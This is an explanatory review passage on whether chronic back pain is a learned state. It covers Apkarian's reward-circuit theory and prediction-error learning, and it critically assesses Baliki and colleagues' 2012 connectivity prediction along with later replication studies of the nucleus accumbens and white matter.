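# Is chronic pain a learned state? Reward circuits, prediction and reinforcement learning

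## What is chronic pain, and what does it mean to call it learned?

Chronic pain is pain that lasts or recurs for more than three months. Sometimes a continuing disease such as arthritis causes it. In many other people the pain goes on long after an injury should have healed, and doctors find no damage that would explain how much it hurts. Since about 2008, several research groups have proposed that the brain has, in some sense, learned such pain. Some proposals focus on brain circuits that also learn about reward and punishment. According to others, the brain keeps predicting pain, and the prediction shapes what the person feels.

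### Pain and its kinds

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage, whereas pain is something a person feels. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field, revised its definition of pain in 2020. It now defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. An experience can therefore count as pain even if no one finds tissue damage.

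Even in healthy people, the pain felt often doesn't match the sensory signal. *Pain and the brain* (Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki, 2010) describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers received the same heat stimulus on the skin of the back and rated their pain continuously. The ratings varied widely between people.

Acute pain is short-lived and usually has a recognisable injury or illness behind it. Subacute back pain has lasted some weeks and may still resolve. Researchers call the passage from acute or subacute pain to chronic pain chronification. *The brain in chronic pain* (Apkarian, 2011) pointed out that the official definition of chronic pain at the time covered pain that outlasts the healing of an injury. Clinicians cannot directly observe the end of healing, so they use a cut-off of three to six months, which Apkarian called arbitrary. Nobody has found a biological event that happens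 at three months. The best-known imaging study of who recovers took patients who had been in pain for 4 to 16 weeks, a range that extends past the three-month cut-off.

*Brain dysconnectivity patterns associated with chronic back pain development* (Wunderlich, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) cites epidemiological work in which roughly 9 to 35 per cent of subacute back pain cases became chronic. The range is probably so wide because definitions differed as well as patients. In the scanner data that Wunderlich and colleagues reanalysed, patients counted as recovered if their pain score fell by 20 per cent over a year, and 23 of 46 did not meet that threshold. A patient whose score dropped from 50 to 40 out of 100 would have counted as recovered while still in considerable pain.

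Doctors also sort chronic pain by its presumed source. Nociceptive pain comes from actual or threatened damage to tissue other than nerves, as in osteoarthritis. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the nerves and brain pathways that serve bodily sensation, as in the pain that can follow shingles. In 2017 IASP added the term nociplastic pain, for pain that arises from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. The usual example is fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain and tenderness. One patient can have more than one type, and back pain is especially hard to classify. Calling pain nociplastic does not imply that it is learned, because nociception can change for reasons unrelated to reward, expectation or experience.

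### The circuit

The nucleus accumbens is a small region in the ventral striatum, deep in the front half of the brain, that is involved in learning from reward and punishment. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is involved in valuation and emotion and sends fibres to the accumbens. Connections from the cortex to the striatum are called corticostriatal.

The accumbens also receives dopamine, a chemical messenger, from neurons in the midbrain. *Reward Circuitry Plasticity in Pain Perception and Modulation* (DosSantos, de Souza Moura and DaSilva, 2017) summarises the recordings that made dopamine central to theories of learning. These neurons fire a brief burst when an unexpected reward arrives, and fire less when an expected reward doesn't come. Most of them fire more for good events and less for bad ones, but a second group responds to both, so calling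 dopamine a pleasure signal is too simple.

In living people, researchers mostly study the circuit through functional connectivity, which is the correlation over time between the signals of two brain regions. A magnetic resonance scanner records these signals, which are related to blood oxygen, throughout the brain every few seconds. A high correlation means that the two signals rise and fall together. It does not show that either region drives the other, because a third region, breathing or head movement can affect both signals.

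### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can improve its behaviour through reward and punishment, offers a mathematical reading of those dopamine bursts and dips. Reward is a number: positive for good outcomes, negative for pain. Value is the total future reward that a learner expects from a state or an action. A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected, and the learner uses it to correct the value. In the simplest case, where one outcome follows an action and nothing after it matters, the rule is

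new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose that bending forward starts with a value of 0, that α is 0.2, and that the first bend hurts (reward −10) while the second does not (reward 0):

First bend: error = −10 − 0 = −10; new value = 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

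Second bend: error = 0 − (−2) = +2; new value = −2 + 0.2 × 2 = −1.6.

The second bend produced a positive error although nothing pleasant happened, because the absence of pain was better than the learner expected. That error reversed only a fifth of what the learner had learned from the painful bend. Psychologists call the gradual loss of a learned response extinction when it happens because the bad outcome repeatedly fails to occur. In animals, extinction seems to form a new memory alongside the old one, which the simple rule leaves out. The value in this example is an expectation about bending. The rule has no term for how much the back hurts while the patient sits still, and a theory of learned pain needs one.

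### Apkarian's proposal

A. Vania Apkarian's laboratory at Northwestern University did much to develop the idea that chronic pain is a disorder of learning. Apkarian (2008), in *Pain perception in relation to emotional learning*, took brain changes in chronic pain patients as a hint of links between the emotional side of pain and emotional learning and memory. Apkarian, Baliki and Geha (2009), in *Towards a theory of chronic pain*, redefined chronic pain as the persistence of a memory of pain, or the inability to extinguish that memory, after an initial injury. Mansour and colleagues (2014), in *Chronic pain*, restated this definition in much the same words.

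In a 2010 review, Apkarian and colleagues explained the reasoning, starting with conditioning experiments. An animal that receives a shock after a tone learns to fear the tone, sometimes after one pairing, and remembers it for weeks or months. To extinguish the fear, the experimenter has to play the tone repeatedly without the shock. Apkarian and colleagues argued that a person in unremitting pain constantly forms associations between the pain and their surroundings, especially when the pain is at its worst. Because the person is never in those surroundings without pain, they have no chance to extinguish the associations. In the terms of the rule above, a kitchen in which the pain always counts as −5 ends up with a value near −5. About ten pain-free visits would bring it back to roughly −0.5, but the patient has none. Apkarian and colleagues suggested that the patient knows the kitchen is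 not to blame, and that the conflict between this knowledge and the associations may be the core of the suffering.

When patients with chronic back pain rated the spontaneous ups and downs of their pain in a brain scanner, high pain coincided with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. When they rated painful heat on the skin, the activity was in the insula, a region that acute pain regularly engages, and their ratings were much like those of healthy people. During the heat, activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated mainly with the insula in healthy volunteers and with the medial prefrontal cortex in patients. The correlation with the prefrontal cortex was stronger in patients who reported more back pain. Apkarian and colleagues took this to mean that the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex were sharing more information, but a correlation cannot establish that.

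They built a model from these pieces. In it, nociceptive signals reach the accumbens, the amygdala and the hippocampus, regions concerned with motivation, emotion and memory. Interactions between these regions and the prefrontal cortex determine how far the pain becomes an emotional state, and the same regions send learning signals that reshape the rest of the cortex. They described the model as "intentionally kept imprecise", and it relied heavily on evidence from back pain. When they overlaid the activity maps for spontaneous pain in several chronic conditions, including osteoarthritis, pelvic pain and pain after shingles, they found no region common to all of them.

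The conditioning argument also has a problem. In standard conditioning theory, cues compete to predict an outcome, so a person whose pain is present everywhere has no reason to associate it with the kitchen in particular. Only fluctuations in the pain could tie it to particular places, so the argument depends on them more than the word "unremitting" suggests. A person can also learn to dread the kitchen without feeling more pain there.

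Apkarian himself acknowledged in 2011 that the theory still lacked direct support. Nobody knew whether the brain differences were a response to chronic pain or came first and predisposed some injured people to it. He wanted studies that scanned the same people repeatedly from early on, and his laboratory published one in 2012.

### Four different claims

"Chronic pain is learned" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

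Calling chronic pain learned can mean that something in how a person learns, or in what they learn while an injury is fresh, raises their risk of chronic pain. To support this claim, researchers would have to measure learning while the pain is still acute or subacute, follow the patients, and show that the measure predicts whether pain persists, even after adjusting for its initial severity. Comparing people who have had pain for years with healthy people cannot establish this, because the pain may have changed how the patients learn. Schlitt et al. (2022) found altered learning about threat and safety in people with chronic pain, and therefore called for longitudinal studies.

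In animals, researchers can interfere with learning. In *Disruption of Persistent Nociceptive Behavior in Rats with Learning Impairment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2013) impaired rats' learning by injecting amyloid-beta, a protein implicated in Alzheimer's disease, into the hippocampus, and also inflamed an ankle. These rats developed less hypersensitivity to heat and touch, and it passed sooner, although the injection had not changed their baseline thresholds. The result fits the risk claim, but the injection may well disturb more than learning, and an inflamed ankle in a rat is quite different from back pain that has lasted for years.

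A separate claim is that learning may maintain the disability that accompanies chronic pain, including resting, guarding and withdrawal from ordinary life, whatever maintains the pain itself. *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* (Cordier and Diers, 2018) describes how pain behaviour could become more frequent when it brings something welcome or spares the person something unwelcome. The natural test is a randomised trial that changes those consequences, or brings patients back to the movements they avoid, and then measures what they can do. Success would not show what causes the pain, since a patient may return to work hurting as much as before.

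The amplification claim is that nerves in the back or the joint are still sending signals, and learning makes those signals hurt more. To support this claim, evidence would have to show that the same measured stimulus causes more pain after conditioning than before, and that blocking the nerve brings relief. *The stress concept in gastroenterology* (2017) lists several mechanisms that researchers have proposed. Conditioning might lower pain thresholds, make it harder to tell one sensation from another, or interfere with habituation, the normal fading of a response to a repeated stimulus.

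Experimenters also have to rule out a cause closer to the injury. Latremoliere and Woolf (2009) explain in *Central Sensitization* that repeated or intense noxious input is enough to lower the threshold of the nociceptive system and magnify its later responses. Some researchers call such changes memory too. Sandkuhler and Lee (2013) describe "memory traces of pain" at the first relays of the nociceptive pathway, and note that opioid drugs can produce similar traces without a noxious stimulus. This is a legitimate use of the word, but such a trace does not require expectation or the nucleus accumbens, so finding one would not support Apkarian's theory in particular.

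The boldest claim is that chronic pain is a learned state that no longer needs any nociceptive input. Discover (2011), a popular science magazine, presented Apkarian's theory this way, saying that neural connections eventually grow so strong that the original stimulus becomes unnecessary. The 2009 definition can be read the same way. In the 2010 circuit model, however, a continuing barrage of nociceptive signals drives the reorganisation. The laboratory's own papers therefore span two claims that require quite different evidence.

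To establish that pain can exist without input, researchers would have to show that it continues when no nociceptive signals are arriving and ends when the learned element is gone. A clean spinal scan is not enough, because nerves around an old injury can stay overexcitable after the wound has closed, as Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes. Even pain in an amputated limb, which seems the clearest case, may depend on input. *Psychological Factors Associated with Phantom Limb Pain* (2018) reports a proposal by Joel Katz and Ronald Melzack that pain from before the amputation leaves a memory, which signals from the stump can then trigger.

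If chronic pain is a conditioned response, conditioning must also be able to produce pain. *Chronic Pain as a Conditioned Response*, an article on the website PainScience, objects that painful and harmless sensations can occur together without the harmless one coming to hurt. People readily learn to fear a cue, but experiments have to show separately that a cue can come to cause pain.

Some findings in the 2010 review count against the boldest claim, at least for certain conditions. Patients with pain after shingles had less spontaneous pain when they wore patches of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, on the painful skin. They knew they were getting lidocaine, so expectation may explain some of the relief, but the simplest explanation is that signals from the skin were still contributing to the pain. In some patients with osteoarthritis, the pain stopped after joint replacement, and grey matter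 density in the brain, which had been low, rose again. Neither case fits the idea of a self-sustaining memory well. That idea is more plausible for back pain with no identifiable source, partly because nobody knows what input to remove.

None of the four claims makes the pain imaginary. Learning physically changes the nervous system, and its effects can be beyond a person's control. Some people who have had chemotherapy feel real nausea when they walk into the clinic, even though they know the building is harmless. IASP defines pain as an experience, so pain that came entirely from learning would still be pain. A learned origin would not put the patient at fault. It also would not guarantee that retraining works, which treatment trials have to test.

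## Did a brain scan predict whose back pain would last?

Apkarian's own laboratory carried out the repeated scans he had called for. In *Corticostriatal functional connectivity predicts transition to chronic back pain*, Baliki, Petre and colleagues (2012) scanned people with subacute back pain and followed them for a year. The pain was more likely to last in patients who started with stronger functional connectivity between the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex. In the abstract, they made the stronger claim that this result implied the circuit was "causally involved" in the transition to chronic pain.

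### Patients and outcomes

The researchers recruited 120 patients and 31 healthy volunteers. The patients had been in pain for 4 to 16 weeks, rated it above 40 out of 100, and had gone at least a year without back pain before it began. The study excluded people with another chronic pain condition, a psychiatric disease or more than mild depression. Patients came back about 7, 29 and 54 weeks after the entry scan.

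The main analysis used 39 patients who completed all four visits. A 20 per cent drop in pain counted as recovery, which put 20 patients in the recovering group and 19 in the persisting group. Another 13 patients formed a separate validation group. Hashmi, Baliki and colleagues (2013) studied a largely overlapping set of 39 patients in *Shape shifting pain*. Average pain fell from 53 to 28 out of 100 in the recovering group and from 58 to 54 in the persisting group.

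When they entered the 2012 study, the two groups reported similar pain intensity and mood. The patients whose pain later persisted scored higher on affective pain, the part of a standard questionnaire that covers how distressing the pain is rather than how strong or sharp it is.

### From scanner signal to score

Each patient had two functional scans of about ten minutes on entering the study. The scanner recorded the whole brain every 2.5 seconds while the patient continuously rated their back pain from 0 to 100 by spreading or closing two fingers in a measuring device. The researchers then removed signals that might reflect head movement or other noise, including the average signal of the whole brain.

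To choose which points in the brain to compare, the researchers found where grey matter density in the accumbens had changed most over the year and drew a small sphere around that point. They correlated the signal in this sphere with the signal everywhere else in the brain, then compared the resulting maps between patients whose pain persisted and patients who recovered. The correlation with one part of the medial prefrontal cortex was stronger in the group with persistent pain, so they placed a second sphere there.

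A patient's score was the correlation r between the two spheres, after a standard conversion that makes correlations easier to average and compare:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The conversion barely changes weak correlations. For example, an r of 0.30 becomes a z of 0.31. In the overlapping sample, Hashmi and colleagues reported average connectivity of 0.38 in patients whose pain persisted and 0.17 in recovering patients.

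### A discrimination of 0.83

Baliki and colleagues' connectivity score had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.83 for outcome at one year. This means that a randomly chosen patient whose pain persisted had an 83% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who recovered. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

In an invented group of seven patients, three go on hurting, with scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, and four recover, with scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a persisting patient with a recovering one. The patients with 0.50 and 0.40 outscore all four who recover, which puts eight pairs in the right order. The patient with 0.20 outscores only two of them, which adds two more. In total, 10 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, or 0.83.

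The share of patients whom the scan would classify correctly is a different figure, and it depends on the cut-off a doctor chooses. With a cut-off of 0.35, the doctor in the invented example would miss one of the three patients whose pain persists and raise no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.18 would catch all three but also flag two of the four who recover.

The value of a positive result also depends on how common lasting pain is. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 would allow a cut-off that sorts about 75 per cent of each group correctly. Suppose a clinic scans 100 new patients, 20 of whom have pain that will last. The test would flag 15 of those 20, along with 20 of the 80 who will recover, so 15 of the 35 flagged patients (43 per cent) would have lasting pain. In the 2012 sample, where pain persisted in nearly half the patients, about three-quarters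 of those flagged by the same cut-off would have lasting pain.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 19 patients whose pain persisted and 20 who recovered, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.96, which reflects only chance in who was sampled.

### How far "predicts" holds

A bigger problem is that Baliki and colleagues chose the prefrontal region because it separated these patients. Among the thousands of points in a brain map, some will separate any two groups by chance. The researchers tried to deal with this by choosing the region on one scan and computing the 0.83 on the other scan from the same visit, and they called the result an unbiased estimate.

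A second scan of the same people guards against noise in a single ten-minute scan, but not against lasting differences between people that happen to line up with the outcome. Suppose someone searched photographs of 39 people for the facial feature that best separated later raffle winners from losers. With enough features to search, they would find one, perhaps ear shape, and new photographs of the same people would confirm it because their ears had not changed. The 0.83 is therefore probably too high as a forecast for new patients.

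Baliki and colleagues noted that the score predicted pain better at later visits, and best at one year. The score had an advantage at the one-year visit because they had picked the region by comparing groups they had defined by the change in pain over that year.

The 13 validation patients provide a better test because they were not used to choose the region. The researchers reported similar discrimination in this group, which makes coincidence less likely. Still, 13 patients yield at most 42 pairs with different outcomes, and moving one patient from one outcome to the other changes many of them. If the AUC there was also about 0.83, its confidence interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1. The same laboratory recruited and scanned both groups, so the result is weak evidence of how the score would do with another scanner or clinic.

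On average, patients had been in pain for 13 weeks when they entered the study, and those whose pain would persist had been in pain for 14. Many therefore already met the three-month definition of chronic pain. The study tested whether pain that had lasted about three months would ease over the following year, not who would develop chronic pain after a new injury. Three months of pain could also have changed the brain before the first scan.

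By the last visit, the study had lost 66 of its original 120 patients through dropout or removal, so the result leaves out more than half of them. Figures from Hashmi and colleagues suggest that the patients who remained were not typical. Their 94 patients with entry scans had been in pain for 9 weeks on average, while the 39 with complete data had been in pain for 12, so the other 55 must have averaged about 7. Some of those 55 may not have finished yet, as the project was still running, but others may have stopped coming because they felt better. If so, the study lost many of the patients who recovered easily, and nobody can tell from the remaining patients how the score would have ranked them.

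The patients were also attending to their pain and rating it during the scans, so the score may partly reflect how the pain felt that day or how they went about the task. A score from patients lying at rest would be easier to interpret as a stable property of the brain. Hashmi and colleagues describe the project's second ten-minute scan as a control task, in which patients tracked an on-screen bar whose length followed their earlier pain ratings. If Baliki and colleagues used that scan for the 0.83, the difference between the groups did not depend on patients rating their pain during the scan. However, Baliki and colleagues mention only pain ratings when they describe the scanning.

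The connectivity score could still be a useful predictor whether it reflected a lasting trait or a passing state, but the distinction matters for what the scan adds to a questionnaire. Baliki and colleagues compared the score with pain measures, and also combined it with pain and drug treatment in a regression. Connectivity was the strongest predictor each time. But they had chosen the brain region because it separated the outcome groups, and had not tuned the questionnaires to do the same. A fair comparison would require fixing both measures in advance and testing them on new patients.

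### The step from prediction to cause

A brain measure could predict perfectly whose pain will last without being the cause. In the persisting patients, those with more positive connections between the accumbens and the rest of the brain reported more affective pain, both at entry and a year later. Strong connectivity may make pain more distressing and help it last. Equally, distressing pain may raise the connectivity, or a worse back problem may cause both the distress and the lasting pain.

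There is some evidence for the last of these possibilities. In the overlapping sample of Hashmi and colleagues, the persisting patients scored significantly higher at entry on a questionnaire about neuropathic pain, with 48 against 34 for the recovering patients. A damaged or irritated nerve could keep pain going for a year and also change how the brain responds to it. The affective scores in that sample no longer differed significantly, although the averages were still 3.1 and 1.4. The two samples shared 30 patients, and with groups this small, exchanging a few people can change which questionnaire shows a significant difference.

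Baliki and colleagues were more careful at the end of the paper than in the abstract. They suggested that the accumbens might contribute to an "aversive teaching signal" that keeps pain intense after an injury has stopped changing. Such a signal would do for pain what the prediction error does for reward. But the experiment included no learning task, and the researchers did not manipulate the circuit. They inferred a role for learning mainly from what the accumbens does in other studies.

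### Grey matter

The researchers also measured grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. Over the year, the total volume of grey matter in the cortex fell only in patients whose pain persisted. Their grey matter density also fell in parts of the striatum centred on the accumbens, in the insula, and in the left sensorimotor cortex, which handles touch and movement.

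At entry, accumbens density did not differ between the groups, but connectivity already did. The loss of density therefore cannot explain the early difference in connectivity, and probably accompanies or follows continuing pain. The loss does not necessarily mean that cells died, because density in these scans is a statistical estimate from image brightness. Baliki and colleagues acknowledged that changes in posture and touch might explain the loss in the sensorimotor region, and cited work in which the thickness of that region recovered after treatment for back pain.

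### The same pain in different regions

Hashmi and colleagues asked whether back pain involves different brain activity once it has become chronic. They compared 94 people who had been in pain for about two months with 59 who had been in pain for more than ten years. While being scanned, everyone rated how their pain rose and fell spontaneously. In the people with more recent pain, activity that varied with the ratings appeared mainly in the insula, the thalamus, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the striatum, much as it does during acute pain. In the long-term patients, it appeared mainly in the amygdala and in the medial prefrontal cortex, where the laboratory's earlier scans had also found it.

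To label these patterns, the researchers used Neurosynth, an automated tool that pools published brain scans. They used it to make separate maps from papers that use the words "pain", "emotion" and "reward". At the more lenient of two thresholds, activity in the newer patients covered 62 per cent of the pain map and 11 per cent of the emotion map. In the long-term patients, the figures were 35 and 51 per cent. The abstract describes activity in the long-term group as confined to emotion circuitry, but this is an overstatement because the activity still covered about a third of the pain map.

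They then followed 39 patients through four scans. In the 19 who recovered, pain-related activity faded along with the pain. In the 20 whose pain persisted, the activity shifted from the pain map to the emotion map. It overlapped more with the pain map in 16 of the 20 at entry, and more with the emotion map in 13 a year later. Repeated practice at the rating task might have contributed to this shift, but it cannot easily explain the similar pattern in the long-term patients.

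Among patients whose pain persisted, those with stronger connectivity between the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex at entry showed a larger increase in the emotion map (correlation 0.52) and a larger decrease in the pain map (−0.44, just short of significance). The first correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation between patients and comes from 20 people. Hashmi and colleagues proposed that the circuit's initial state sets off a series of "emotionally-driven learning events" that reorganise the brain. The scans fit that proposal, but they would also fit gradual changes in attention, coping or the source of the pain.

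Activity in a region that often appears in studies of emotion does not show that a patient has become more emotional. The persisting patients' depression scores barely changed over the year. Hashmi and colleagues rejected the idea that these patients were confusing fear or sadness with back pain, and pointed out that the amygdala responds to many kinds of important or uncertain events. In persisting patients, activity in the emotion map increased while activity in the reward map stayed the same, which fits poorly with a theory centred on reward.

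### White matter and anatomy

The laboratory also looked at white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. Ali Mansour and others in the group reported in *Brain white matter structural properties predict transition to chronic pain* (2013) that 12 patients whose pain persisted and 12 who recovered already differed in fractional anisotropy when they entered the study. Fractional anisotropy is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly water in the tissue moves along one direction. It is high where fibres run parallel and lower where they are damaged or where healthy fibres cross, so a difference does not show what is physically unusual about the tissue.

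The researchers found that the white-matter differences accurately predicted who would still be in pain over the next year. Scienceline's *Is the brain hard wired for pain* (2013) gives a success rate of 80 per cent and describes the prediction as retrospective, meaning that the researchers made it after the study had ended, not at patients' first visits.

Vachon-Presseau, Tétreault and colleagues (2016), in *Corticolimbic anatomical characteristics predetermine risk for chronic pain*, extended the follow-up to three years. Pain was more likely to persist in patients who had more white-matter and functional connections among the dorsal (upper) medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the accumbens. A smaller amygdala was a separate risk factor. The prefrontal region used in the 2012 study was lower in the brain, so the two results may concern different connections within the same broad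 circuit.

Together these brain measures accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in pain persistence, which means the model's estimates would correlate at about 0.77 with patients' outcomes. It does not mean that 60 per cent of chronic pain comes from the brain, or that the scan is right 60 per cent of the time. Models of this kind also tend to fit the patients used to build them better than new patients. Negative mood and variants of opioid-related genes also contributed, but only indirectly, through brain anatomy.

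Northwestern University's *Unlocking the Brain's Role in Pain* reports that the patients who developed chronic pain also had a smaller hippocampus, and gives the number of patients as 159. Scientific American's *The Chronification of Pain* reports 39 patients over three years, perhaps the number who completed the study.

These four studies are far from independent. Hashmi and colleagues took 30 of the 39 patients they followed from Baliki and colleagues' sample, so the stronger early connectivity they found in patients whose pain persisted is mostly a repeat of the 2012 result. The white-matter and three-year studies came from the same laboratory, studied the same kind of patient and probably included many of the same people. They add new measurements, but a chance peculiarity of this group could affect all the results. Only tests in other patients, such as *A multisite validation of brain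 white matter pathways of resilience*, can rule that out.

### Vulnerability or learning?

The first scans in the 2016 study took place after the pain had begun, so the study could not have shown that some people have a vulnerable brain before they hurt their back. Yet the word "predetermine" in the paper's title suggests this, and Scientific American reported that the network was more densely connected "even before the onset of back pain".

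A vulnerability may still have existed before the injury. The connectivity difference was present at the first scan and a year later. If continuing pain had been building it up, one would expect it to grow over that year. Northwestern University also described the anatomical risk factors in the three-year study as stable, and the link with gene variants, if it holds up, suggests that the vulnerability predates the injury. But a measure that stays constant from week 13 onwards could have changed a great deal in the first 12 weeks.

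Comparison with healthy people does not settle whether pain raised connectivity in the persisting group or the high connectivity came first. Baliki and colleagues found that recovering patients resembled the healthy volunteers, but this could happen in either case. Suppose that a quarter of all people have a lifelong tendency to high connectivity, with an average of 0.38, and that everyone else averages 0.17. A healthy group would then average 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.22, which researchers could hardly tell from 0.17 with 17 volunteers.

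Other findings suggest more of a process, in which the brain changes as pain continues. Patients whose pain persisted lost grey matter density during the year, and their pain-related brain activity moved to other regions. In *Nociception, pain, negative moods and behavior selection*, Baliki and Apkarian (2015) wrote that the brain both adapts with pain and imparts risk of chronic pain. These views are compatible, because a vulnerability might be a tendency to learn too strongly from pain or to unlearn it slowly.

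The scans are better evidence that patients differed early on than that their pain was learned. A brain can change over a year of pain because of drugs, poor sleep or lack of exercise, and none of these studies measured what the patients had learned. To separate the explanations, researchers could scan people before a planned operation that often causes lasting pain, and again in the first weeks afterwards. They would also need to test learning directly, for instance by measuring how the accumbens responds when a painful stimulus ends.

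## Has the prediction held up in other patients and analyses?

To repeat the 2012 test directly, researchers would scan new patients with subacute back pain, measure the correlation between the same two spheres, and see a year later whose pain had lasted. Most later studies changed at least one part of this design. Park, Baker and colleagues measured the same connection, but in people who had already been in pain for years (*Altered resting-state functional connectivity within corticostriatal and subcortical-striatal circuits in chronic pain*, 2022). Makary, Polosecki and colleagues measured the size and slow activity of the accumbens (*Loss of nucleus accumbens low-frequency fluctuations is a signature of chronic pain*, 2020). Mina Mišić and colleagues tested white matter at three sites (*A multisite validation of brain white matter pathways of resilience*, 2024). Wunderlich and colleagues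 applied a new analysis to scans from the original Northwestern project, which are in the public OpenPain database. Löffler and colleagues (2022) came closer to the original test, but scanned patients during a reward-learning task.

| Study | People | Measure | Outcome rule | Result | Relation to the 2012 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 32 women with fibromyalgia, 37 healthy women; 31 OpenPain patients with chronic back pain | Connectivity between accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex, at rest | None (one scan) | Lower in both patient groups | Same connection, no test of prediction |
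| Makary and colleagues | 40 with subacute and 28 with chronic back pain, 30 healthy | Accumbens volume and slow fluctuations | Pain persisting at follow-up | Volume smaller early on; fluctuations lost only in the chronic phase | Related measures |
| Mišić and colleagues, New Haven | 28 with subacute back pain | Fractional anisotropy, whole-brain search | More than 30% less pain at one year | Higher in one tract in patients who recovered | Related measure, new patients |
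| Mišić and colleagues, Mannheim | 46 with subacute back pain | Anisotropy in that tract | More than 20% less pain at six months | AUC 0.66 (0.53 with a 30% rule) | Related measure, new patients |
| Mišić and colleagues, Chicago | 58 with subacute back pain | Anisotropy in that tract | At least 30% less pain at one year | AUC 0.70 | Related measure, original project's patients |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 46 with subacute back pain, 43 healthy | Number of abnormal connections per brain region | 20% less pain at one year | AUC 0.87 (0.81 with a larger test group) | New measure, original project's patients |

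### Lower connectivity in long-standing pain

Park and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits how far researchers can adjust an analysis to suit the results. They expected the connection to be altered in fibromyalgia but did not predict whether it would be stronger or weaker. It was weaker in the patients than in healthy women. With Baliki and colleagues' coordinates, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The connection was also weaker in the OpenPain patients, who had had back pain for 15 years on average.

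Park and colleagues scanned people only once, so they could not test whether connectivity predicts anything. The connection might be strong while pain is becoming chronic and weaken over the following decade. However, Apkarian's laboratory had earlier found a stronger correlation in patients in pain for almost eight years, so time alone does not easily explain the reversal.

Park and colleagues suspect that the task made the difference. Their participants lay in the scanner without a task, whereas the earlier patients rated their pain or received painful heat. Zhang, Gewandter and Geha (2021), in *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain*, describe a case in which the task clearly mattered. Researchers had developed a whole-brain pattern called the tonic pain signature from scans of healthy volunteers with capsaicin, the hot substance in chillies, on their tongues. The pattern tracked pain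 intensity in patients with subacute back pain only while they were rating their pain, and in patients with chronic back pain only at rest. If accumbens connectivity similarly depends on the task, a clinic that scanned patients at rest could not rely on the 2012 score.

Differences between scanners may also have contributed to the back pain result, because the patients' scans came from OpenPain and the healthy women's from Stanford and Duke. The fibromyalgia comparison is safer, because both universities scanned patients and healthy women. Among the patients with fibromyalgia, the connection was stronger in those who were more anxious by temperament (correlation 0.49) and had no clear relation to pain severity (0.15). The more anxious patients were therefore closer to the healthy average, which makes it hard to treat weak connectivity as a simple sign of illness.

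*Contemporary evidence for central nervous system mechanisms underlying chronic pain perception* (Willgens, 2026) lists another study, which found altered accumbens connectivity in complex regional pain syndrome, a condition of severe limb pain that usually follows an injury. The finding extends the evidence to another kind of chronic pain but is not evidence about who develops it.

### A smaller accumbens

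Makary and colleagues found that subacute patients at risk of chronic pain already had a smaller accumbens than healthy people, and that it remained smaller once the pain had become chronic. The review *Association between Chronic Pain and Alterations in the Mesolimbic Dopaminergic System* gives the sample sizes shown in the table.

Accumbens activity changed only later, in the chronic phase, when it lost some of its slowest fluctuations, which take between about 37 and 100 seconds to rise and fall. Makary and colleagues saw the same loss in two groups of chronic patients from different sites, and used it to classify patients accurately in two further data sets. This finding therefore has more independent support than the 2012 connectivity score, but it cannot be used to predict who will develop chronic pain, because the loss appears only after the pain has become chronic.

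The difference in accumbens volume might be an early sign that pain will last, but Makary and colleagues found it by comparing at-risk patients with healthy people. To be useful in a clinic, a measure has to separate patients whose pain will last from those who will recover. Baliki and colleagues had compared those two groups and found no difference in accumbens grey matter density when they entered the study. Both results can be true, since volume and density are different measurements and the studies compared different groups.

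Poor sleep could also help explain why a small accumbens and lasting pain go together. In *Left nucleus accumbens volume is associated with poor sleep in hip osteoarthritis*, Egorova-Brumley, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) studied 34 people with painful hips. Those who slept worse had a smaller left accumbens, even after adjustment for age, sex, brain size and pain severity.

Egorova-Brumley and colleagues also reported that the left accumbens was about 10 per cent smaller in their patients than a published norm of 429.67 cubic millimetres. But their table gives the patients' average as 430, almost the same as the norm. Their test statistic implies an average of about 386, so the table may be wrong. Either way, a norm from another study is a poor substitute for a control group.

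### White matter at three sites

According to the review *Role of the Prefrontal Cortex in Pain Processing*, the white-matter measure Mansour and colleagues used in the Northwestern patients correlated with functional connectivity between the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex. A test of white matter in new patients therefore has some bearing on the 2012 result.

Mišić and colleagues searched the white matter of the New Haven patients for places where fractional anisotropy differed between those who recovered and those who did not. They found one in the right superior longitudinal fasciculus, a large bundle that links the frontal lobe with regions further back on the same side of the brain. Anisotropy there was higher in the patients who recovered. They then measured anisotropy in the same place in patients from Mannheim and Chicago.

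The researchers tested the region on patients they had not used to find it, which avoids the main weakness of the 2012 score. However, they acknowledged that they had access to all the data during the analysis, which can bias a model's development. The AUCs of 0.66 and 0.70 are modest, but more believable than a higher figure from a single group.

However, the Mannheim result depends on the definition of recovery. In New Haven, where the researchers found the region, patients counted as recovered if their pain had fallen by more than 30 per cent, while in Mannheim a fall of more than 20 per cent was enough. When Mišić and colleagues applied the 30 per cent rule to Mannheim as well, the AUC dropped to 0.53, which is close to chance. This may be because the Mannheim study followed patients for only six months and admitted people who had had earlier episodes of back pain, although a clinic would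 also see patients with earlier episodes.

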